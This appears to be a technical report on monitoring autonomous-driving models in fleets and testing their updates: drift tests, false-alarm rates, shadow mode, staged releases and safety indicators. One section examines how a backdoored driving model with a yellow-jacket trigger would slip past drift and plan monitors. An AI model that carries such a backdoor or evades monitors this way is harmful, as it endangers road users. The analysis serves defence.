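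*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) used this idea in SelfOracle, which monitored driving networks in a simulator. Signs of trouble appeared in images up to 60 frames (about six seconds) before the car misbehaved, and the false-alarm rate stayed fairly close to the level the researchers had set. *DeepGuard* (2021) relied on the same kind of error. More recent work uses other scores. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), for example, uses gradients, which training procedures use to adjust weights, to detect new weather, new cities and unfamiliar manoeuvres.

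In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) got a very different result with VAD, an end-to-end planner, on recordings from nuScenes. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. The planner failed on 1,606 of 5,119 frames. The table gives each monitor's AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

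| What the monitor used | AUC |
|---|---|
| How unfamiliar the front camera image was | 0.500 |
| How unfamiliar the bird's-eye features were | 0.526 |
| The planner's internal features, with training on past failures | 0.844 |
| The car's motion, the route command and the planned path, with training on past failures | 0.900 |
| All of the information in the previous two rows | 0.890 |

Unfamiliarity predicted VAD's errors about as well as guessing. SelfOracle probably did better because its researchers had put anomalies into the simulated tracks, so strange images and bad driving often occurred together. The nuScenes test frames resemble the training frames, and VAD made errors in scenes that looked ordinary. Unfamiliarity can still be useful on such data, since it scored 0.729 when Advani and colleagues used it to predict errors in LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps.

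The 0.900 also calls for some caution, because speed alone can reveal some of the planner's errors. A faster car covers more ground in the three seconds the path describes, so its errors in metres tend to be larger. When the researchers instead tested how well monitors could identify paths that would come within a metre of another road user, the best scored only about 0.70. These researchers, too, tested the planner only on recordings.

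A shift in the inputs may do no harm. If a city repaints its buses, every image of a bus changes, but the detector may still recognise the buses. In the Michigan snow data, lidar detection sometimes improved as the snow got heavier. A drift test would raise an alarm in both cases if the change was large enough.

Harmful concept drift can leave the inputs looking normal. After a city bans right turns on red, the camera records the same junction, light and empty road. D stays near zero, the autoencoder rebuilds the image accurately, and the model may remain confident in a turn that is now illegal. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) explain that concept drift is hard to detect because something the model doesn't observe has changed. They recommend checking alarms against information from outside the model.

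For a fleet, that information might include maintenance records, weather reports, roadworks permits and traffic rules. The pattern of alarms also helps. If only one car raises an alarm, a technician should look at its lenses. If all the cars in one city raise alarms, the weather or the roads have probably changed. If the alarms follow one software version across several cities, the update is the most likely cause.

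### When parts of the system disagree

A company can also look for contradictions in a car's data. The lidar may register a solid object where the camera network finds an empty road, or two differently trained models may give different answers. If a pedestrian is detected in frames 1, 2, 4 and 5 but not in frame 3, the model almost certainly missed them in frame 3. These checks need no labels, and they may catch errors even in scenes that resemble the training data.

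Comparing detectors can't reveal a mistake that they all make. Suppose two detectors each miss 2% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.04% of the time, and they disagree about 3.9% of people. If half of each detector's misses are shared, perhaps because both trained on the same labels, both miss 1% of people, which is 25 times as many, and they disagree about 2%, which is about half as many.

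In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether inconsistency over time gives enough warning of a failure. They ran three driving networks in a simulator and recorded collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. One monitor measured how much recent plans and controls changed from step to step. Their own monitor, a small probe, used the network's internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map. It was trained on earlier failures to recognize patterns that tended to precede them.

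| Driving network | Failures with a warning, consistency / probe | Average warning in seconds, consistency / probe |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50.5% / 49.7% | 0.63 / 0.70 |
| UniAD | 57.3% / 72.5% | 0.77 / 1.12 |
| VAD | 72.3% / 71.3% | 1.16 / 1.23 |

The researchers counted a missed failure as a warning of zero seconds and ignored warnings more than two seconds ahead. The probe was clearly better than the consistency check for UniAD and about as good for the other two. A warning 0.7 seconds ahead leaves little room to stop, because a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres in that time.

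Both monitors were allowed false alarms on 5% of frames, or about three seconds in every minute of normal driving. No passenger would accept a car that braked each time. Their scores may be more useful for choosing which recordings to send to the company, where a false alarm wastes only some bandwidth and a reviewer's time.

The monitor can drift as well. When Liang and colleagues tested it on new routes with its thresholds fixed, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%, depending on the network and the routes. An over-the-air update would cause more trouble, because a probe trained on one network's features would presumably fail on the replacement network, as the old policy did in Li and colleagues' stitching experiment. Engineers would then have to retrain and recheck the probe with every new model.

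### Hard braking, interventions and citations

Events on the road are the closest measure a company has of whether its model still drives well. The company can count hard braking, near misses, calls to remote assistants, complaints and citations. In cars with driver assistance, it can also count how often the driver takes over. If a right turn on red has become illegal, a citation or a complaint may be the first sign that the model still treats it as legal.

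Each count can change for reasons other than drift. Cars brake harder in heavy traffic, and drivers intervene less as they come to trust a system, even if it drives no better. A count also needs the right denominator, such as the number of stopped school buses encountered instead of miles driven.

Serious events are usually too rare to reveal drift quickly. Waymo's school-bus citations in autumn 2025 came to roughly 1.7 a week. If that were the normal rate, an alarm set at six citations a week would go off by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. If the rate then doubled, the alarm would go off in only about 12% of weeks, so the company would wait about eight weeks on average to detect the change. Waymo found its fault sooner because its monitoring flagged individual events and engineers investigated them.

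### Three hundred false alarms a day

A monitor that works well in one car can become unusable in a fleet. Take 3,000 cars, each tested once an hour for ten hours a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm per test. Even when nothing is wrong, the company gets

3,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 300 false alarms a day

Now suppose five cars have fogged lenses, and each hourly test has an 80% chance of detecting the problem. These cars produce 40 genuine alarms a day alongside about 300 false ones, so an engineer who opens an alarm at random has a 12% chance of finding a real fault. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues list alert fatigue, in which people check alarms less carefully after seeing many false ones, as one of the main problems that practitioners report.

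The company could reduce false alarms to one a day across the whole fleet by making each test stricter, cutting the false-alarm rate per test from 1% to 1 in 30,000. A fault that shifts a car's hourly average by three times its typical random variation (three standard errors) would then trigger an alarm in 16% of hours instead of 75%. The average wait for an alarm would rise from a little over one hour of driving to about six.

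Pooling data from the right cars lets a test catch small changes without raising many false alarms. The next table compares three ways of testing a fleet of 3,000 cars, with 100 cars in each of 30 cities. Each method is set to give one false alarm a day. The "single-car fault" moves one car's hourly average by three standard errors. The "citywide change" moves the hourly average of each car in one city by half a standard error.

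| Method | Tests per day | Chance of catching a single-car fault per test | Chance of catching a citywide change per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car, every hour | 30,000 | 16% | 0.02% |
| Each car, once a day | 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 3% |
| Each city, every hour | 300 | 1% | 99% |

Averaging measurements from 100 cars reduces random variation by a factor of ten, which makes a small citywide change detectable within an hour. But it also makes one fogged lens among 99 clean ones harder to detect. Testing each car separately once a day finds the fogged lens, but not until evening. A fleet operator would probably need both tests. The calculation assumes that cars and hours vary independently, which isn't quite true. One thunderstorm affects every car in a city, so in practice pooling would help less and produce more false alarms.

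To help detect drift, each car could send a short summary instead of video, such as a table of how often each brightness level occurred, and a server could add the summaries together. Cars have limited computing power, but some monitors need very little. On a data-centre chip, Liang and colleagues' probe increased the driving network's running time by between 0.2% and 2.7%. Luys and Verbeke's *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps* describes a detector for small devices that compares each input with a few stored cluster centres. They tested it on motor bearings, not in cars.

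#### Tests that never stop

Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes false alarms likely even for a single car. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, a car with no drift has a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 300 tests, or 30 days of driving. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often someone checks the results.

One of the simplest sequential methods adds up small deviations. The Page-Hinkley test can take the form

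Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − δ)

and raises an alarm when S passes a chosen limit. Here xₜ is today's measurement, μ is the normal average and δ is a tolerance. Suppose the cars in one city normally brake hard twice per 1,000 miles, the tolerance is 0.5 and the limit is 5. If the rate rises to 4, S grows by 1.5 a day and passes the limit on the fourth day. If it rises only to 3, S grows by 0.5 a day and the alarm comes on the eleventh day. A rule that waited for a single day above 5 would miss both, ignoring random variation. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms and a longer wait.

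This form alone doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate over unlimited time. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that does. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the error since deployment > upper bound on the original error + tolerance

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so engineers can check it every minute without raising the false-alarm rate. The tolerance keeps harmless changes from triggering an alarm. If the test allows a 1% chance of a false alarm over a car's entire monitoring period, 3,000 healthy cars will produce at most about 30 false alarms in total, compared with 300 a day. However, the test is slow to detect drift because it averages over all cases so far. If a model makes errors on 2% of its first 3,000 cases and 5% of the next 1,000, the average rises only to 2.75%.

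This test needs at least some labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that estimates where the first is likely to be wrong. The second model's estimates were poor, so the researchers used them only to sort cases into likely high and low errors, and tracked the share of high ones. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, the method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false.

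The method did less well on real changes. On US census data from different states and years, it caught 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift began. Only 2% of the alarms were false. The false-alarm guarantee also requires that the second model flag no more correct answers in the new conditions than it did before. Because that model learned from past errors, nothing in its training would lead it to flag a right turn that became illegal last week.

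### An alarm ten minutes after an update

In July 2026, Weiß, Prakash and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart reported how drift detectors responded to a real software update in a connected-vehicle system (*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*). They used four small unmanned vehicles that parked themselves with help from seven services on a central server, and measured each service's processor time and memory use once a second.

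Three detectors monitored these measurements: a Page-Hinkley test, a KS test with an alarm limit of D = 0.15, and a test based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average while allowing for measurements that normally rise and fall together. The system alerted an operator only if all three detected drift. If the detectors were independent and each had a 1% false-alarm rate, they would all raise false alarms at once only one time in a million. Because they monitor the same data, they are not independent, and the real protection against false alarms is weaker.

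After the update, processor use in one service swung between zero and nearly 100%. About 600 seconds later, all three detectors agreed that drift had occurred. For that service, D had risen from 0.1475 to 0.2234. The alarm limit was 0.15, so this detector was already close to an alarm before the update. One update and one alarm are too few to reliably estimate a false-alarm rate or a typical delay.

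The update also made an existing fault detector worse. Its F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52, then rose to 0.65 after the researchers retrained it with feedback simulated from known answers. A company that updates its software may therefore have to update its monitors too.

Weiß and colleagues monitored servers, not a driving model, which matters for detecting updates that make a car drive worse. A drift test on camera images would miss such a regression because the streets look the same the day after an update as the day before. A test on the model's internal features would probably raise an alarm after every update, good or bad, because the new network arranges its features differently.

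### Does the safety case still hold?

A drift alarm is more useful if engineers know which safety argument it affects. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It contains many claims, such as "the car stops for school buses with flashing lights", and assumptions about the world. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to connect such claims to safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means that the claim no longer holds.

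AutoVision News gives the example of a car that runs over its owner's foot when summoned from a parking space. The manufacturer counts such incidents against a threshold set somewhere between once in a billion summonses, which might be acceptable, and once in a hundred, which plainly isn't. The article also describes how a developer's assumption could fail if it designed its system to expect trees beside roads and a tree then fell across one.

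*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by employees of Volkswagen group companies, distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm and incidents that have already occurred, from leading indicators, which count warning signs such as a fail-safe that switches on unexpectedly. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. A sensible leading indicator for the school-bus claim might be how often the camera network's output switches between "flashing" and "not flashing" for the same bus's lights.

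An SPI within its threshold does not prove the claim. Suppose the safety case allows one illegal pass per 10,000 stopped school buses, and the fleet has met 20,000 without an illegal pass. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 per 10,000. The company would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to support its claim. After an update that changes how the car responds to buses, it can't simply carry over the old count.

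A large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and an indicator may miss some violations of the claim it monitors. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" that check the other indicators. If a crash occurs and no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold beforehand, the monitoring has a gap, and engineers should add or change an indicator. This check is sensible, but it finds the gap only after the crash. The paper argues for the approach but doesn't test it on a fleet.

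When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company can slow the cars down, keep them out of certain areas or take them off the road while it works on an update. Waymo, for example, kept its cars away from roads likely to flood. These measures help only if the indicator reacts early enough, so the trade-off between delay and false alarms applies here too.

### Would any of these monitors notice a backdoor?

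Drift tests will almost certainly fail to detect a backdoor while it is dormant, because they measure change, and a model that has carried the backdoor since its first day on the road hasn't changed.

Detection is more likely when the trigger appears, but a score that measures how unfamiliar an image is may still miss it. The trigger in *BadDreamer* was a delivery rider in yellow, a common sight in a city. The reference set may also contain the poison. If engineers train an autoencoder on the same recordings as the driving model, and 5% of those recordings show the rider, the autoencoder learns to treat the rider as normal. As with a test set, using data from a separate, trusted source would avoid this.

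Monitors that judge the planned path have a different weakness. The poisoned planner continued straight ahead, as cars do most of the time, so a monitor trained to recognise bad plans from the car's motion and path would not detect the problem unless it also had independent information that someone was in the way.

Disagreement checks look the most promising. The poisoned world model left the rider out of its predicted frames, but a lidar detector trained on other data would still register a solid object there. The next camera images would also show the rider, so comparing them with the model's predictions could expose the error within moments. Both checks are hypothetical, and the attack might also affect a second network trained on the same poisoned recordings.

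A crash would appear in the outcome counts, but an attacker who uses the trigger once adds only one event, which barely changes the rate. If the company had kept enough recordings from the fleet, investigators who suspected that the yellow jacket was the trigger could search them for other riders in yellow and compare how the cars responded to them and to riders in other colours.

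## How is a new version tested before and during its release?

Fleet monitoring finds a fault only once the faulty model is driving. Before full release, a company puts each candidate version through a series of tests called gates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order: tests on scenarios held back from training, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital copy of the real system, shadow mode and a limited release. Full release comes after engineers have also tested the monitoring and the procedure for restoring the old version. Vehicle developers add test tracks and supervised drives on public roads.

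### Fixed test sets

In the release check that needs the fewest resources, engineers run the candidate and the current version on the same labelled recordings. They split the results by condition, such as rain, darkness or type of road user, because an overall average can hide negative flips, which are cases the current version gets right and the candidate gets wrong.

Splitting the results by condition leaves few cases in the conditions that matter most. Suppose a test set has 50,000 pedestrians, but only 200 of them appear on rainy nights. Of those 200, the candidate misses 16 that the current version found and finds ten that it missed. Even if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this bad would occur about one time in six. The engineers need more data from rainy nights before they can tell whether the candidate is worse.

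A fixed test set also becomes less trustworthy the more often a team uses it to choose between candidates. If 20 candidates all have a true miss rate of 2% for pedestrians, and each is tested on 1,000 independent cases, the luckiest will typically appear to miss about 1.2%. A team that ships that candidate will believe it has cut the miss rate by almost half, but a fresh test set would show no improvement.

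These tests reveal errors in single outputs, in situations that someone has collected and labelled. They reveal little about how the car will drive. For example, the perception network passed its map test but then made the old policy drive badly.

### Recorded drives

In replay, engineers feed sensor data from a past drive to the candidate version and compare its plans with what the car did. They can rerun every incident the fleet has recorded, so replay is a good way to test a fix against the event that prompted it and confirm that older fixes still work.

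Replay becomes unreliable when the candidate chooses a different manoeuvre from the recorded car. If the recorded car waited at a junction while a van went by, and the candidate pulls out instead, the recorded van keeps its speed and drives through the place where the car would now be. A real driver might have braked, so the replay may show a crash that would never have happened. Replay can also hide a danger, such as when the candidate hesitates at a crossing and a real pedestrian might step out, but the recorded one stays on the kerb.

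Small errors also don't build up in replay. A car that steers one degree off course is half a metre to the side after 30 metres. In replay, the next image still comes from the recorded position in the middle of the lane, so the candidate never has to recover from its own mistake.

### Simulated traffic

In a closed-loop simulation, each action the model takes changes its next input, and simulated road users respond to what the car does. Engineers can therefore see errors accumulate and test manoeuvres that no car has performed. The results depend on how realistically these road users behave. If every simulated driver brakes promptly when a car cuts in, a version that drives aggressively will look safe.

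*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review whether a release is ready. One criterion uses simulation to test conflicts that another road user starts, for example by running a red light. Waymo compares the candidate release with a model of a human driver who is sober and watching the danger. Each scenario counts for or against the candidate, depending on whether the candidate avoids the collision and how badly people would be hurt. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score.

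Another criterion is the predicted number of collisions per million miles, broken down by severity. To make this prediction, Waymo combines real collisions and near-collisions from its tests and past operations with simulations of how events could have turned out. It compares the result with the rates for human drivers and for its own earlier releases, so the review also checks whether an update has made the system worse.

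The review also covers obedience to traffic rules. For behaviours it gives priority, Waymo can measure success per encounter, which would be the right measure for stopped school buses. The paper came out in May 2025, three months before the release that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses. Favarò and colleagues don't list the priority behaviours. Stopping for school buses may not have been among them, or the tests may have contained too few cases in which the car thought it was blocking a bus.

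Another criterion covers scenarios that could cause severe injuries, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Waymo considers how quickly it is still discovering new types of scenario. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, shows why this rate is useful. If 40 types of near miss have each occurred exactly once among 10,000 near misses, about 0.4% (40/10,000) of future near misses will be of a type not yet seen.

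Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They want the industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore learn what Waymo looks at, but not what score would stop a release. The decision also depends partly on judgement, because the researchers say nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide that a vehicle is ready. Favarò and colleagues note that Aurora and Gatik, which develop self-driving trucks, have also published safety-case frameworks.

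### Tracks and supervised drives

Waymo was already testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads when it published *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). A closed-course test uses the car's actual brakes, sensors and computer, so it can reveal a plan that arrives a fraction of a second late or a braking command the car can't carry out. But engineers stage the scenes, so the test contains few surprises.

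New systems are often driven slowly at first. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) put a driving policy trained in a simulator into a real car. The policy could request up to 35 km/h, but a separate safety layer held the car to 15 km/h during initial tests. The cap was sensible, but it limited what the tests could show, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and is more than five times as long at 35 km/h as at 15.

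During tests on public roads, a trained supervisor sits ready to take over. Each takeover may indicate a fault, but it also prevents engineers from seeing what would have happened without it. They can simulate that, but as with other simulations, they can't be sure how other people would have behaved. A test of 100,000 miles will probably include no serious crash, however well or badly the new version drives, so supervised driving is mainly useful for finding fairly common faults.

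### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the candidate runs in a car on live sensor data, but the current version keeps control. The procedure has five steps:

1. Both versions receive the same camera, lidar and map data.
2. Each plans a path. The car follows only the current version's path.
3. Software on board measures the difference, such as the distance between the two paths or whether just one of them brakes.
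4. If the difference is large enough, the car saves the seconds before and after it.
5. The company collects these recordings and decides which version was right.

In a customer's car, the human may be in control instead, and engineers then compare the candidate with what the driver did.

Running two large models at once takes spare computing power. A car whose computer can barely run one could run the candidate less often or upload recordings for comparison in a data centre. Uploading loses one advantage of shadow mode, which tests the candidate on the real hardware, with real delays.

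Shadow mode can reveal faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI components that control robots, first in an isolated test environment and then in shadow mode. In an average run, shadow mode revealed 17 extra cases in which the new component's actions had drifted towards or past set limits, and eight cases in which it kept retrying actions. The isolated tests had found none of the retry problems, which appeared only with live timing. The tests involved robots rather than cars, and the counts depend on the upgrades chosen for testing, but a driving model could have the same kind of fault.

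A company can also use shadow mode to gather evidence that a candidate is safe. Guissouma, Zink and Sax (2023), in *Continuous Safety Assessment of Updated Supervised Learning Models in Shadow Mode*, proposed assessing updated models continuously in this way. Supervised learning means training on labelled examples, so assessing such a model requires correct answers for new data. These can come from the same sources as in fleet monitoring, such as later events and human labellers. Engineers could then keep a running error rate for each condition and approve the candidate only when the upper bound on every rate falls below a limit. If they check the figures every day, they need a sequential test, or they will eventually approve a bad candidate by chance.

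#### What a disagreement proves

For decisions with a single right answer, the rate of disagreement puts a limit on how much worse the candidate can be. Let b be the share of cases in which only the candidate is wrong, c the share in which only the current version is wrong, and d the share in which they disagree. Then

candidate's error rate − current version's error rate = b − c

and b + c can't exceed d. If the versions disagree in 0.5% of cases, their error rates differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. Nobody has to label anything to establish this.

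The limit applies to the average rate of disagreement between two versions, so it gives little protection in rare situations. For example, two versions could disagree in 0.5% of all cases but in every case that involves a stopped school bus.

A disagreement also doesn't show which version is right. Suppose the versions disagree in 1% of a million decisions, and people review 400 of those 10,000 cases. They prefer the candidate in 220 and the current version in 180. The estimated improvement is

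1% × (55% − 45%) = 0.1 percentage points

and the uncertainty from such a small sample runs from about zero to 0.2. Reviewing disagreements is still far more efficient than reviewing random decisions, because 400 random ones would include only about four disagreements.

When the two versions disagree, sometimes both are right, since a car can pass a parked van at several safe distances. One difference can also be logged many times. If the candidate would have moved off five seconds earlier and the models plan ten times a second, the log contains 50 disagreements about one decision. Engineers therefore need to count each series of disagreements as one episode.

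Agreement between the two versions doesn't rule out errors that both make, or a dormant backdoor.

Shadow mode has the same weakness as replay. The current version is driving, so its actions lead to every situation the candidate sees, and nobody reacts to the candidate's plans. For example, if the candidate would have stopped too close behind a lorry, the test doesn't show whether it could then have pulled out.

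The mix of situations during a shadow test matters as much as the test's length. Shadow mode might have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, because the two versions would have clearly disagreed. The old one would have waited beside the bus, while the new one planned to drive on. But the faulty version came out on August 20, and cars in a shadow test earlier that summer would have encountered few school buses.

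### Release to part of the fleet

A staged release, also called a canary release, first gives the new version control of a few cars. Other road users then react to its driving, which doesn't happen in shadow mode.

Engineers learn most if they randomly choose which cars get the new version first and compare them with cars still running the old one in the same cities and weeks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this A/B testing and recommends it only after shadow mode has limited the risk. A comparison group could have settled one of the questions about Waymo's August release. Both groups would have met more school buses when term began, so an increase in incidents in only one group would have pointed to the software.

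Members of Tesla's Early Access Program received FSD v15 first. They may drive on different roads from other owners and watch the system more closely, so a low crash rate among them could partly reflect careful supervision.

A small release quickly reveals common faults but can miss rare ones. Waymo has reported that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so 1% of the fleet covers about 40,000. If an update released to that 1% makes cars brake for no reason once every 1,000 miles, the company will see about 40 cases in the first week. Waymo's school-bus fault led to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a week on 1% of the fleet would have had about a 3% chance of producing even one citation.

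A staged release can still limit the harm from a rare fault, because the company may recognise the fault from a single event. Eight weeks passed between the first known school-bus event and the last repair. If only 5% of Waymo's fleet had run the new version during that time, there would have been about one-twentieth as many illegal passes.

### How many miles does it take?

Some faults have no obvious signature, and engineers can find them only by noticing that crashes have become more frequent. This takes a great many miles. If serious events occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, which gives

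95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/n

A million miles without a serious event is therefore compatible with a true rate of three per million.

Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles. To show that a new version does better without relying on earlier evidence, a company would need to drive it 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had three such crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. To show that a new version is no worse than the existing fleet, Waymo would need to drive it about 271 million miles without such a crash, as many as its cars had driven in all their years of driverless service.

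Detecting an increase in serious events can also take millions of miles of driving. Suppose the old version has one such event per million miles, and engineers want a test that detects a doubling of that rate 90% of the time and gives a false alarm no more than 5% of the time. After 13 million miles, they expect 13 events if the rate is unchanged and 26 if it has doubled. Counts like these follow a Poisson distribution, so an alarm set at 20 events will go off 4% of the time for an unchanged version and about 90% of the time for a version with double the rate. With much less driving, the two distributions overlap too much for any alarm level to meet both goals.

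The calculation treats the old rate as known exactly. If engineers have to estimate that rate by driving the old version as far as the new one, they need about 25 million miles with each.

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's whole fleet would cover 13 million miles in a little over three weeks. This weekly figure is consistent with the company's total mileage, which rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), to 271.3 million three months later. But if only 5% of the cars had the new version, they would need 65 weeks to cover 13 million miles. The table applies the same test to the crash rates that Waymo reports.

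| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed to detect a doubling | Time, whole fleet | Time, 5% of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 19 million | 5 weeks | 1.9 years |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 0.29 | 45 million | 11 weeks | 4.3 years |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.011 | 1.2 billion | 5.6 years | 113 years |

A company that replaces its model every few weeks cannot tell from crashes alone whether any one version doubled the rate of serious injuries.

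Even these times are optimistic, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. If the car's own driving contributes to one injury crash in five, an update that doubles those crashes raises the total by only 20%. Detecting that increase would take about 350 million miles, or 20 months with the whole fleet.

Adding up miles from many versions doesn't solve the problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that the event rate can be treated as constant only if the vehicle stays the same and its driving conditions don't change statistically. But Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many successive software versions, in a growing number of places.

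The paper uses another approach, conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the record on the road with evidence from before release. Suppose earlier tests make engineers 90% sure that the candidate has the old rate of one event per million miles, and leave a 10% chance that the rate is two. They then see five events in 5 million miles. Exactly five events are about 4.6 times more likely at the old rate than at the doubled one, so the chance that the rate has doubled falls from 10% to 2.3%. This is useful evidence from far fewer than 13 million miles. But the result is only as reliable as the initial 90%, and the tests behind that figure may all have missed the same fault. The method is conservative because it assumes the least favourable starting beliefs that the evidence allows.

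### Minor events as a substitute

Companies get answers sooner by counting events that happen more often, such as hard braking. If the cars normally brake hard once every 10,000 miles, engineers can detect a doubling of that rate after 130,000 miles. Waymo's whole fleet would cover that distance in under six hours, and 5% of the fleet would cover it in less than five days.

This works as long as minor events rise and fall with serious ones, which they may not do from one driver to another. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars have had about 183 injury crashes and three serious ones, a ratio of 61 to 1. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes gives an expected ten serious crashes. If ten were the true average, three or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time. Waymo adjusts the human injury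 figure upwards for unreported crashes but doesn't adjust the serious-injury figure, which brings the two ratios closer together. If the ratio differs between humans and a robotaxi, it may also differ between two versions of the robotaxi's software.

Hard braking can be a misleading proxy for safety. Suppose a new version brakes earlier and more often for people near the kerb. Hard braking increases, but collisions with pedestrians may decrease. Engineers who judged the version by hard braking would reject it even if it were safer. They could also accept an unsafe version that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus, because it neither brakes hard nor hits anything.

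A count of all crashes can also mislead, because many are very minor. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. A new version that had fewer scrapes in car parks could lower the total even if it drove worse at junctions.

Engineers can avoid some of these errors by weighting each near miss by how badly it could have ended. Waymo does roughly this with its predicted collision rate, which uses simulated outcomes. The estimate is available much sooner than real crash data, but it again depends on how well the simulator represents what people would have done.

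### Going back to the old version

Rolling back to the previous version, as Tesla did in 2021, is the quickest remedy when engineers know that an update has made driving worse but don't know why. The old version also has a record of miles driven, which is still relevant if the roads haven't changed much since.

Restoring a model's old weights may not be enough to undo an update. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration as a unit, because a model depends on how other software prepares its data. In a car, the configuration could include the map format, the camera calibration and the alarm limits of the onboard monitors. If the new release changed the map format and a rollback restores only the driving model, the old model may process the map incorrectly. Engineers need to rehearse rollbacks to find such problems in advance.

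A company may have good reason not to go back to the old version, which may have a serious fault that the new one fixed. Waymo corrected the school-bus fault with a hotfix, so it kept the other changes in the August release. But a hotfix is also a new version and has to pass the gates again, and an urgent one may leave little time for them.

### How much must be tested again after a small change?

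With conventional software, engineers can often limit their tests to the part that changed. Guissouma and colleagues (2022) used contracts to do this for over-the-air updates. A contract specifies the conditions a component's inputs must meet and the behavior guaranteed when they do.

Suppose a cruise-control component has a contract that guarantees it will request braking within 100 milliseconds when the gap is too short, assuming the radar measures distance to within half a metre. Even if an update rewrites everything inside the component, the surrounding components can still rely on it as long as the new version assumes no more and guarantees no less. Engineers then have to verify only the new version against its contract. If the new version needs distances accurate to 20 centimetres, they must check the radar as well.

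A car model with ten optional features has 1,024 possible variants, so carmakers have a strong reason to avoid retesting every variant in full after an update. Guissouma and colleagues describe each variant by how it differs from another, so that engineers can identify the variants an update affects and verify only the differences. They tried the method on three updates to an adaptive cruise control system, using a laboratory mock-up of a car's electronics.

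Retraining a network undermines both parts of a contract. Engineers can't prove a guarantee such as "detects every pedestrian within 50 metres". They can only measure how often it holds on test data, and the measurement applies to one set of weights. *Transfer Assurance* says developers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the training data will affect a model. Current practice therefore requires a full assessment of the retrained model and a new safety case. The paper calls for ways to make this work more proportionate to the size of the change.

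Assumptions are just as hard to write down. In the stitching experiment, an ordinary interface check would have passed because the numbers had the right format and nobody had specified what each one meant.

One apparent way out is to leave a separate safety monitor unchanged and rely on it to catch the driving model's mistakes. The accident rate would then be

rate of dangerous plans × share that the monitor misses

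and engineers would have to measure only the rate of dangerous plans again after each update. Suppose the old model makes 100 dangerous plans per million miles. Of these, 90 follow another car too closely, and the monitor catches them all. The other ten misjudge a junction, and the monitor misses one of them. The result is one accident per million miles. A new model makes only 50 dangerous plans, but 25 of them are at junctions. The monitor misses a tenth of those, so the accident rate rises to 2.5. The monitor hasn't changed, and the new model makes half as many dangerous plans, yet accidents are two and a half times as frequent. The share that a monitor misses depends on the mistakes that the model makes, so engineers have to test the pair together.

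A company can reuse its test scenarios after retraining, but not the old results. Automated tests in a data centre are cheap to repeat in full, unlike track tests, supervised drives and time on the road.

### Why carmakers find frequent releases hard

Guissouma and colleagues report that carmakers usually release software every three months during development and every six months once production has begun. In the interview study led from Volvo Cars, Nouri and colleagues identified nine obstacles to more frequent releases. Some stem from the slow impact and hazard analyses, and others concern the work that follows those analyses.

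A security mechanism may violate a safety requirement, or a safety mechanism may violate a security requirement, so teams that change one must recheck the other. Hardware also limits what an update can change. If an update raises the car's top automated speed, the sensors need a longer range, and a carmaker can't replace sensors over the air.

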